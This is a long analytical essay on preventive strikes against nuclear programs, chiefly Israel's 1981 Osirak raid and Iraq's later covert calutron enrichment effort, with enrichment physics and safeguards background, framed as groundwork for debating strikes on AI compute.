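# Military strikes on hidden and hardened nuclear facilities, and what they imply for striking AI compute

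## How does a nuclear weapons program work, and what would count as stopping one?

Several times since 1981, states have bombed another state's nuclear facilities to keep it from building nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor at Al Kibar in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, attacked Iran's uranium plants at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan, and on 28 February 2026 the two began a new round of attacks on the country. Iraq is also a second case, because inspectors found a large secret program there after the 1991 Gulf War. Some writers on artificial intelligence now want governments to be ready to strike AI compute, meaning the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that power and cool those chips. Whether the nuclear record supports that idea depends on what the strikes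 achieved, which is hard to judge without knowing what a weapons program consists of.

### Two routes to fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, either plutonium or uranium rich enough in the isotope uranium-235. A shortage of this material is the main obstacle to states building bombs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). A state that cannot buy or steal the material has to make it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes this as the hardest and most visible of three stages. The other two are building the weapon and fitting it to an aircraft or missile.

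The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where uranium-238, which makes up 99.3% of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. A reactor produces about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that a 30-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time makes roughly 10 kg a year. That is a little more than one bomb's worth. The plutonium is mixed into intensely radioactive spent fuel, so a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically, using heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment.

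A reactor can't be moved and is hard to hide. Infrared satellites can search for its waste heat, and detectors can pick up the xenon and krypton it leaks, according to Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in MIT News' *Explained*. A determined state can mask some of these signs, but not easily. A reprocessing plant is harder to find, since even a pilot-scale one can separate enough plutonium for weapons, but it is useless without a reactor to feed it.

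The uranium route to a bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to, ideally, 90% or more. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or faster. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them into cascades, each passing its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

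A centrifuge plant needs little space or power. A plant of 1,000 centrifuges would draw about 200 kilowatts and cover some 500 square meters, according to *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, estimates about twice that area, or two and a half basketball courts, based on the spacing at Natanz. The plant's power use is less than a hundredth of the small plutonium reactor's heat output. The centrifuges are also portable, and workshops in other cities can make their parts. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded from the history of twenty countries that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that secret plants are enormously difficult to detect.

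### Why uranium at 60% is almost at 90%

Enrichment percentages mislead most people at first, because most of the atoms that have to be removed are gone by the time the uranium reaches 5%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Reaching 5% means removing about 860 of the others. Going from 5% to 60% means removing about 130 more, and going from 60% to 90% means removing only four more.

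Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so engineers use a more exact measure. A plant splits a mass of feed F into product P and waste, or "tails", W. Uranium in must equal uranium out, and the same holds for uranium-235:

F = P + W  and  F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

where each x is the fraction of uranium-235. The effort is the separative work S, which MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives in a form equivalent to this:

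S = P·V(P) + W·V(W) − F·V(F),  with V = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

Separative work is measured in kilograms, called separative work units (SWU). For a given technology, the energy and equipment a plant needs grow in proportion to the separative work required.

This example starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Making one kilogram at 90% then takes (0.900 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work S is about 193 SWU. The same calculation gives 125 SWU for a kilogram at 60%. Making one kilogram at 90% takes 1.5 kg of the 60% material, and producing that material took 1.5 × 125, or about 188 SWU, which is 98% of the total work needed to get from natural uranium to 90%.

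| Starting material | Needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work left | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 56 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 18 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gets 97% for a target of 93%.

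Suppose a bomb takes 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and a state has a single cascade of 174 centrifuges, each providing 4 SWU a year, which is Iran Watch's assumption for one of Iran's mid-range models. The cascade would need nearly seven years to produce that much from natural uranium, but only two months from uranium already enriched to 60%. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) estimate that with the larger capacity Iran had in late 2024, it could make the uranium for a bomb from its 60% stock in a week or less, using only four cascades. An attacker could therefore destroy nearly all of a country's centrifuges and still leave it close to a bomb, if the 60% uranium and a few centrifuges survived.

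### Turning the material into a weapon

Weaponization covers every step from fissile material to a working device. The simplest design, the gun type, brings two pieces of highly enriched uranium (HEU, meaning 20% uranium-235 or more) together very fast. An implosion weapon squeezes a sphere of uranium or plutonium with precisely timed explosives. It needs less material, and all plutonium weapons use this design. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could trust a basic version of either design without a nuclear test.

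Little of this work needs a special building. Kemp told MIT News that assembly could happen in an office building or even a big kitchen, and that detection is nearly impossible by then. One step, converting uranium hexafluoride into metal, does need dedicated equipment. The June 2025 strikes damaged the plants at Isfahan that Iran had used or planned to use for it.

Estimates of how long weaponization takes vary widely, partly because they measure from different starting points. Holdren reports a range of a month to a year once the material is in hand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2022) estimates one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts, but only if the facilities exist, the builders have rehearsed the process and every non-nuclear component is ready. A state can do that preparation years ahead, before it has any fissile material,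 as Iraq did.

### What inspectors check

The IAEA, which is linked to the United Nations, runs the system known as safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons agrees to report its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the reports. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They plan this work around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. This is roughly what a first bomb might require, allowing for losses in manufacture.

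Safeguards can detect violations but cannot physically prevent them. They work best at declared sites, which a state has reported. An undeclared facility is one that the state had a duty to report but did not. For decades inspectors concentrated on declared material. The discovery of secret work in the early 1990s led the International Atomic Energy Agency to try to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

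Safeguards have gaps even on paper. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1993 that a state could openly accumulate material under safeguards, leave the treaty and then claim the material as its own. Kemp said in 2018, while inspectors still had broad access in Iran, that the most powerful insights into Iran's program came from traditional intelligence, not inspections.

### Hidden and hardened

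A facility can be hard to destroy because it is hidden or because it is hardened. A hidden facility is one whose existence, location or purpose the attacker does not know. A hardened facility is covered by rock, soil or concrete, though its location may be public knowledge.

Much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 was hidden. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections while it pursued several enrichment methods at sites the inspectors did not see. The main plant at Natanz is hardened. Its centrifuge halls are underground, but inspectors visited them until two weeks before the 2025 attack. Fordow was at first both hidden and hardened. Iran built it in secret, deep underground, to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, and after it was publicly exposed in 2009, only its depth protected it.

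An undeclared site is one that a state has not reported to the IAEA. Whether it is also hidden depends on what the would-be attacker knows, and a foreign intelligence service may have watched it for years. Even a declared plant may contain hidden things, if no outsider can confirm their number or location.

### Force, intelligence and timing

A strike has to meet three requirements, and the chapters on individual cases examine each of them.

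Force means getting enough explosive power through any defenses and rock to the part of the target that matters. An ordinary reactor building requires modest force, but a hall deep underground may require more than most air forces have.

Before an attack, intelligence has to establish where the site is, what it is for and whether a duplicate exists. Afterward, it has to supply a battle damage assessment, which estimates what the bombs destroyed and how long repairs will take. Bombing can make that assessment harder. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency stopped its inspections when the June attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for safety. Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, and by September the agency could no longer establish where Iran's enriched uranium was.

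Outsiders tend to underrate how much stopping a program depends on timing. A reactor is most vulnerable before it starts up. Once it has run, bombing it may scatter radioactive material over the surroundings, and some of the plutonium may already be elsewhere. An enrichment program becomes harder to stop as its stockpile grows, because the main target shrinks from an industrial plant to a few containers. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium metal would fill less than a liter and a half. Warning also gives a country time to prepare for a strike. On the day Israel's attack began in June 2025, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials.

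Timing also distinguishes preemptive strikes from preventive ones, though politicians use the words loosely. A preemptive strike answers an attack that is about to happen. The classic test, from the nineteenth-century US secretary of state Daniel Webster, is a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation", as quoted in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran (2026)*. A preventive strike targets a capability that may become dangerous later, so bombing a reactor or a centrifuge hall to stop a future bomb is preventive, even if the attacker calls it preemptive. Governments prefer the preemptive label, which has better standing in law. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the 2026 attack on Iran as a response to an imminent threat. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence,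 and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines that claim. The political scientist Stacie Goddard, cited by Noon Post, observes that Israeli leaders routinely call their strikes preemptive when they look more like preventive wars.

### Four things "stopped" can mean

People often conflate four outcomes when they claim that a strike "worked". The simplest is that the building is destroyed. Satellite images can often show this within days, at least above ground, but they show little else. In September 2025, the IAEA could report extensive damage at Natanz but did not know the condition of the nuclear material there.

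It is harder to establish that an attack delayed a state's capability. The delay is the difference between when the state could have a bomb after the attack and when it could have had one without the attack, and the second date can't be observed. The delay also depends on what survived. Iran Watch estimates that a secret plant of 1,044 centrifuges could make the fuel for five weapons in 45 days if it started from uranium enriched to 60%, but would need more than four years if it started from natural uranium. The damage at Natanz and Fordow is compatible with either starting point, and neither estimate includes the time to build the plant.

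Stopping a program can also mean ending it, when the state disbands the budget, staff and network of sites that make it up. This can happen without bombing. Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to dismantle Libya's centrifuge program, and most of the equipment went to the United States by ship, as Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* recounts.

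A state may close a nuclear weapons program and still want the weapon, or at least the option of building one. IAEA investigators found that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort from 1999 to 2003. Documents that Israeli intelligence later obtained indicated that Iran meant to preserve the work afterwards by keeping a team of experts together and dividing the activities into open and covert ones. South Africa gave up the aim of having a bomb, although its engineers still knew how to make one. It built six weapons in the 1980s, then took them apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and opened its facilities to inspectors.

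Aims are the least visible of the four and probably matter most over the long run. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the lasting barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons were institutional rather than technological, and that a state's view of its own security played a major part. Two decades later Kemp argued that the spread of centrifuge know-how might force governments to work on motives again. Bombing can destroy a building or a cascade, but it could either strengthen or weaken a state's motives for building a weapon. Holdren wrote in May 2026 that Iran's incentives to build one were surely greater than before that year's attacks.

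## What did Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak take, and did it slow Iraq or spur it?

Advocates of preventive strikes cite Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor more than any other. In June 1981 eight aircraft destroyed Iraq's largest reactor in under two minutes, and when Iraq invaded Kuwait nine years later it had no nuclear weapon. Scholars disagree about how much the raid had to do with that, and some think it may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

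### What France sold, and on what terms

Late in 1974 Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), estimates that it could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France declined to sell one, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt (thermal) research reactor of its own Osiris model and a much smaller companion called Isis. The French combined "Osiris" and "Iraq" into Osirak, while the Iraqis named the pair Tammuz 1 and 2. Construction began in 1976 at Tuwaitha, southeast of Baghdad.

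Osiris-type reactors are designed to bombard test materials with neutrons. The core sits in an open pool of ordinary water and is visible from above. Osirak gave Iraq two possible ways to get bomb material. Iraq could take the reactor's fuel, which was weapons-grade uranium enriched to 93%, or make plutonium by placing natural uranium in and around the core. Separating the plutonium would require hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Italy sold Iraq some, along with other laboratories.

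The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* lists the conditions of the sale. French personnel would manage the reactor through 1989, cameras would record activity around the core, and lead seals would secure the fuel rods. France would withhold fresh fuel if it found evidence of misuse. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors would visit too. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) reported that about 150 French and Italian technicians worked at the site.

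In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", though he added that this was not the reactor's declared purpose.

### Two air raids

Iran attacked the site first. On 30 September 1980, eight days into the Iran-Iraq War, four Iranian Phantom jets crossed the border, and two of them dropped to low altitude and flew on to Tuwaitha. Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012) relays eyewitness reports of two bombs bouncing off the reactor dome, but Air Force Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) describes the jets firing rockets and guns. The CIA reported the next day that "only secondary buildings were hit". The raid still disrupted the project. Some 400 French staff left the country, and Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the plant was unsafe.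 The inspectors returned in January 1981, worked at night under a wartime blackout, and accounted for all the French fuel.

Before the attack, Israel spent years trying to stop the reactor by other means. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005), by a US Air Force pilot who interviewed several of the Israeli policymakers, describes seven years of diplomacy, most of it aimed at France. In April 1979 explosions at a French port damaged reactor parts awaiting shipment and delayed the project by about six months. The next year an Egyptian engineer who worked for Iraq was murdered in a Paris hotel room. Many people have attributed both acts to Israeli intelligence.

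In October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin raised the question of an air strike with his cabinet. The head of military intelligence and the deputy prime minister, among others, doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a strike would work. Shimon Peres, leader of the opposition, warned Begin in a secret memo that "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst".

The main obstacle to attacking Osirak was distance. The reactor's concrete dome was only several inches thick, and an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb could penetrate it. But the reactor's site, Tuwaitha, lay more than 600 miles from Israel, beyond Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and most Israeli aircraft could not carry a full bomb load that far without refueling. Planners considered a commando raid but rejected it because it would have needed well over 200 people and endangered the foreign scientists. Israel got a suitable aircraft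 by luck. The United States had been due to sell F-16s to Iran, canceled the sale when the Shah fell, and offered the aircraft to Israel ahead of schedule. With extra fuel tanks, an F-16 could make the round trip.

On Sunday 7 June 1981 eight F-16s took off from a base in the Sinai, each carrying two unguided bombs, escorted by six F-15s. Israel owned guided bombs, but the planners didn't use them because they worried that bad weather might defeat the guidance. They calculated that eight direct hits would destroy the reactor and that sixteen well-aimed bombs had a 99% chance of doing it. The formation crossed the desert at 100 to 150 feet in radio silence. King Hussein of Jordan saw the jets pass his yacht in the Gulf of Aqaba and sent a warning to Iraq, but it never reached anyone in authority. At Tuwaitha the air defense crews were at supper with their radars switched off.

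The bombing lasted about 80 seconds. According to Ford, fourteen of the sixteen bombs struck within 30 feet of the reactor's center. Air Force Magazine attributes both misses to one pilot, a senior commander who had talked his way onto the mission without the full training. One French technician died, and reports of Iraqi deaths range from none to ten. All the Israeli aircraft returned. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the United States delayed deliveries of more F-16s until September.

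The CIA reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the bombs had destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and the control room next to it, both above ground, but had done little or no damage to many components below ground. The smaller French reactor, the Italian laboratories and the fuel survived. In November 1981 inspectors found all 39 French fuel assemblies, which held about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly half of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The CIA judged that the raid had eliminated the option of diverting fuel. That was too confident, since Iraq tried to turn its safeguarded uranium into a weapon shortly before the 1991 war, according to the Arms Control Association.

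### Why June 1981?

The first fuel had reached Iraq in June 1980, but the large reactor had still not run a year later. Israeli intelligence expected it to start operating between July and November 1981. Bombing it once it was running would spread fallout across Baghdad, so Israel had to strike by early summer to avoid this.

Begin also faced an election that June and trailed Peres in the polls. Ford argues that Begin ordered the strike mainly because of domestic politics and that, according to his own intelligence, he had time to try other methods. Some advisers thought Iraq could not have enough material for a weapon before 1985. Yet Begin had won the cabinet's agreement in principle months earlier, and had set an attack for 17 May before postponing it at Peres's request. Peres hoped for help from François Mitterrand, the incoming French president, who had promised to remove the reactor's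 military potential. Once elected, Mitterrand concluded that the existing contract bound him. Begin believed that Peres would never order the raid as prime minister. The reactor's approaching start-up gave Begin a deadline, and the election probably made him less willing to use all the time he had.

Israel needed little intelligence work to find the reactor. Its location was public, and the CIA director had given Israel almost unlimited access to American satellite pictures of the site. (Unredacted reports that Iran passed its own reconnaissance photographs to Israel, but this rests on unsourced Iranian accounts.) But Israel lacked a reliable estimate of how far the reactor could take Iraq toward a bomb.

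### How much plutonium could Osirak have made?

The rule of thumb for plutonium production, a gram a day for each megawatt of heat, would give a 70-megawatt reactor about 23 kg a year if it ran 90% of the time. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, used a similar figure of 25 kg. But the rule works for reactors that burn natural uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238. Fuel enriched to 93%, like Osirak's, contains very little uranium-238 to convert into plutonium. Osirak could have made plutonium in quantity only if someone had added uranium to it for that purpose, so estimates of its output depend on the assumed amount and placement of that uranium.

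| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | under 1 kg (implied) | 10 to 30 years |
| CIA, 1983, uranium only in empty core positions | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| An IAEA official | about 2 kg (implied) | 4 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |
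| CIA, 1983, uranium blanket around the core | up to 10 kg | under 1 year |
| IAEA safeguards chief, 1981, best possible arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |

Most of these figures come from Reiter. The last is from *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981) by Hans Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time of the raid. The 8 kg in the right-hand column is the agency's "significant quantity", and the two implied figures assume that a bomb needs that much.

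Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, which reproduces a briefing by the National Security Archive in Washington, concludes that Israel exaggerated the reactor's capabilities. Israel's plutonium estimate was far too high for normal operation but reasonable as an upper limit, since Gruemm, who thought the raid unjustified, allowed for as much or more. The CIA gave a low figure and a high one, and the high one depended on a blanket of natural uranium packed around the core. Gruemm's figure depended on the blanket plus 15 to 20 uranium elements inside the core. The disagreement over how much plutonium the reactor could produce is therefore largely about whether Iraq could have installed and used such an arrangement undetected.

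Richard Betts argues in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that even a working reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb, because Iraq had made no move toward building a reprocessing plant. Iraq had indeed made no move toward a large plant, but the CIA thought it was working hard to get the means to extract plutonium, with Italy as the main supplier. Italy had finished a radiochemistry laboratory in Iraq in 1978. A first bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, so small-scale equipment might have been enough if Iraq was patient.

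### Would anyone have noticed, and would France have acted?

Gruemm had no doubt that inspectors would have caught Iraq making plutonium. The pool was open, so an inspector looking down would have seen a blanket at once. The blanket might also have needed its own conspicuous cooling equipment. Automatic cameras would have covered the periods between visits. The reactor would also have consumed several cores' worth of fuel a year, all of it from France. The CIA reached a similar view, estimating that Iraq would have needed about six core loads instead of the usual three or four, a demand the French were bound to notice. Reiter adds that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required some 1,200 separate movements of radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kg each, in and out of the pool, with French technicians on the premises.

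Some criticisms of the inspections were sound. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981) objected that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976, that they had to give notice, and that their authority was narrow. Iraq had already shut inspectors out once, after the Iranian raid, and had imposed a blackout, which kept cameras from recording in unlit rooms. The stricter regime that Gruemm described, with visits every two weeks once enough fuel was on site, was still a plan, and he was defending his own department. Critics also pointed out that the Italian laboratories lay outside safeguards. Gruemm replied that safeguards would apply as soon as the laboratories held nuclear material, but that would work only if someone knew when the material arrived.

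Even so, Iraq probably could not have bred a bomb's worth of plutonium in Osirak's pool without the French finding out. The IAEA's later failure in Iraq is weak evidence against this, because the inspectors missed work at places they never visited, while many foreigners would have been present at Osirak.

A better argument for the raid supposes that Iraq would have broken its commitments openly. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, whom Gruemm quotes, accepted that safeguards worked as long as a state respected them, but worried that a state could renounce them or leave the treaty on three months' notice. Detection would then no longer matter, and Iraq's ability to build a bomb would depend on how much material it already held. Its single 12 kg load of French fuel was too little for a bomb by the IAEA's measure, but three such loads would have been enough.

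In the late 1970s France developed Caramel, a reactor fuel enriched to about 7%, too low for a bomb. Iraq refused it, and France, which did not yet have a commercial supply of Caramel, shipped the first load of fuel at 93% as the contract required. Reiter suggests that France might have supplied only Caramel during the 1980s even without the raid. After the raid, France insisted on Caramel for any replacement reactor. Caramel would have prevented Iraq from diverting the fuel to a bomb, but the CIA noted that Iraq could still have made plutonium in a reactor running on less enriched uranium.

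It is harder to judge whether France would have cut off supplies if it had caught Iraq cheating. France had promised to, and it had already refused to sell Iraq the more dangerous gas-graphite design. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that declassified American documents strongly suggest the Europeans had secretly contained Iraq's ambitions before the attack, though secret containment would have done little to reassure Israel. France's promise was also open to doubt, because France bought Iraqi oil, took more than a quarter of Iraq's $3.5 billion in defense spending, according to Ford, and had turned down Israeli appeals for six years.

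Reiter answers that if France had cared only about money, it would have rebuilt the reactor, since Saudi Arabia offered to help pay. France never rebuilt it, but this is weaker evidence than he suggests, because declining to rebuild a destroyed reactor in a country at war is easier than shutting down a paying customer's working one. Iraqi indecision also played a part. A British telegram of December 1981, summarized in NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), attributes slow progress in the talks to Iraqi uncertainty about the site and the fuel.

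### Was there a weapons program to stop?

Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. American diplomats told Italy in July 1979 that they strongly believed Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

There is much less evidence of an organized effort. The former Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but a colleague and two former weapons inspectors have questioned how much Hamza knew or how accurately he reported it. At about the same time, Saddam jailed two of his best nuclear scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar, which is hard to reconcile with a crash program. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with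 Jafar and other scientists after the American invasion of 2003. She found that the effort before the raid was "both directionless and disorganized" and lacked the large facilities outside international oversight that a weapon would have required. She concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before.

*The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, a CIA paper from June 1983, identified no weapons program in Iraq, but that is weak support for Braut-Hegghammer's view. By her account, as the New Statesman quotes it, Iraq had set up a well-funded secret program in September 1981, with its own organization and staff. If the CIA missed that program for nearly two years, it could have missed an earlier one too. Her view therefore rests on the Iraqi testimony. Those witnesses had some reason to present their work as a response to Israeli aggression, though their story fits what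 Saddam is known to have done.

Saddam released Jafar in September 1981 and put him to work on the bomb. Reiter quotes Saddam telling Jafar that Iraq would need something to deter Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. The program then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. According to exportcontrols.info, the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Hamza put the number at 12,000 within six years of the raid.

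This growth partly reflects how badly Saddam now wanted the bomb, as many writers say, but it also reflects how much harder his task had become. Iraq had bought Osirak as a finished reactor, along with French engineers to run it. After losing it, Iraq had to learn to enrich uranium, and doing that for the first time, in secret, takes far more people and money. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack created the program and also forced it onto a more difficult and time-consuming technical route. Even so, she finds that after a decade of gross inefficiency Iraq stood on the threshold of a weapons capability.

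### The case that the raid bought time

Supporters of the raid can accept nearly all of this and still think Begin was right. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, concedes that the raid "merely set back" the program but argues that this was enough, because Saddam invaded Kuwait before he had a bomb, and the inspections and sanctions that followed the war kept him from ever getting one. According to Tamsett, the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to turn from plutonium to enrichment, where it ran into supply and engineering problems that it could not solve in time, so it went to war in 1991 without a weapon. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, later thanked an Israeli commander for making the job easier.

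Estimates of the delay vary widely. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put it at as much as 15 years. Ford says five to ten. The Israeli analyst Shai Feldman said three or four, but he considered only how long Iraq would take to replace the reactor. Reiter thinks there was no substantial delay, and Betts finds no evidence of any delay.

The boldest claim for the raid is that without it Iraq would have had a nuclear option by 1990. The schedule lends this some support, because French management of the reactor was due to end in 1989. If the reactor had started up in 1981 and run through the decade, Iraq would have had experienced operators of its own, a stock of fuel on site and no French managers by the time of the Kuwait crisis. It could then have expelled the inspectors and used whatever material it had. This danger is more plausible than secret production under French supervision,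 and Reiter's arguments about detection do not fully answer it.

His other arguments do weaken it. France supplied the fuel in limited amounts, could stop sending it, and was already trying to replace it with a less dangerous kind. More importantly, Iraq needed more than fissile material. By 1991 its scientists had not mastered the explosive lenses for an implosion weapon, the device that starts the chain reaction, or the conversion of enriched uranium into bomb parts. A plutonium bomb would also have needed the first two. Reiter concludes that Iraq would probably have had no weapon in 1991 even if Israel had left the reactor alone. A supporter of the raid could reply that scientists with a few kilograms of plutonium might have solved those problems sooner, which is possible but can't be shown.

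Amos Yadlin, who flew on the mission, has claimed that the Iraqi program was "never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best. Israeli sources said in 1989 that Iraq had launched a secret crash program after the raid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). Estimates differ on how close Iraq came to a bomb. Betts suggests that Iraq might have had one if Saddam had waited another year before invading Kuwait. Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994. His later timeline seems more credible, because Iraq had only one working centrifuge in August 1990 and planned to build a thousand.

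### What the counterfactual leaves open

Better archives might settle some of these questions, such as what France would have done about the fuel. Others can't be answered because they concern decisions that nobody had to make.

One open question is when Saddam would have started a secret program if the reactor had survived. Reiter concedes that strict inspections at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret anyway, and claims only that the raid probably made this happen sooner. If Iraq would have started in 1983 regardless, the raid destroyed a reactor and gave the secret program a head start of at most two years. If Saddam would have neglected the nuclear effort during the war with Iran, the raid did Israel serious harm.

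It is also unclear whether Osirak would have run at all. Iran had bombed it once, had driven most of the French staff out of the country, and stayed at war with Iraq until 1988. If the reactor had kept shutting down, with its foreign supervisors coming and going, it would have made less plutonium but been harder to inspect. Both sides in the dispute tend instead to imagine it running steadily through the 1980s, either under reliable inspection or as a constant danger.

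The largest uncertainty is whether Saddam would have invaded Kuwait in August 1990 whatever the state of his nuclear program. Pollack's argument depends on his doing so, and Reiter's comparison of what Iraq would have had by 1991 uses the same date. If Osirak had put a bomb within reach, Saddam might have waited for it before invading. He might also have invaded and lost even with no secret program and no prospect of a bomb.

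## How did Iraq hide a second program, and what found and ended it after 1991?

The program that Jafar ran after the Osirak raid was still secret when Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In January 1991, American air planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. By that October, inspectors had found 21 such sites, including two large enrichment plants and a weapons design center.

### What Iraq built

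In late 1981 Iraqi scientists compared the known ways of enriching uranium and chose electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The machine, which the Americans called a calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a magnetic field. The field bends their path into a curve of radius

r = (1/B) · √(2mV/q)

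where B is the strength of the field, V the accelerating voltage, and m and q the mass and charge of the atom. Uranium-238 is 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, so its curve is about 0.6% wider. If the radius is one meter, the two kinds of atom land some 13 mm apart after half a turn, and separate pockets catch them. One pass enriches uranium far more than one centrifuge does, but each machine handles very little material. A plant therefore needs many machines, with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

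*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) gives three reasons why Iraq chose such a clumsy method. The United States had declassified much of the technology, export controls did not cover the main equipment, and the machines had no high-speed parts that inexperienced engineers would struggle with. The Iraqis improved on the American magnets and called their version the "Baghdadtron".

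In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build the first plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraqi builders then put up a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km to the northwest. Each was meant to turn natural uranium into 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. Each might have made 40 to 50 kg from slightly enriched uranium, but Iraq apparently found none on the world market. An American weapons designer who joined the later inspections estimated that Iraq's bomb would have needed about 35 kg. The two plants together would therefore have taken about 14 months to make enough for one bomb from natural uranium.

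Tarmiya never came close to producing its first 15 kg. It was at least a year behind schedule by August 1990, and Albright estimates that it would have reached that amount no earlier than 1992. By the time of the war it had made about half a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4%, according to the Persian Gulf War Illnesses Task Force's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf* (2000), a study by US intelligence agencies. Half a kilogram at that enrichment contains about 20 grams of uranium-235.

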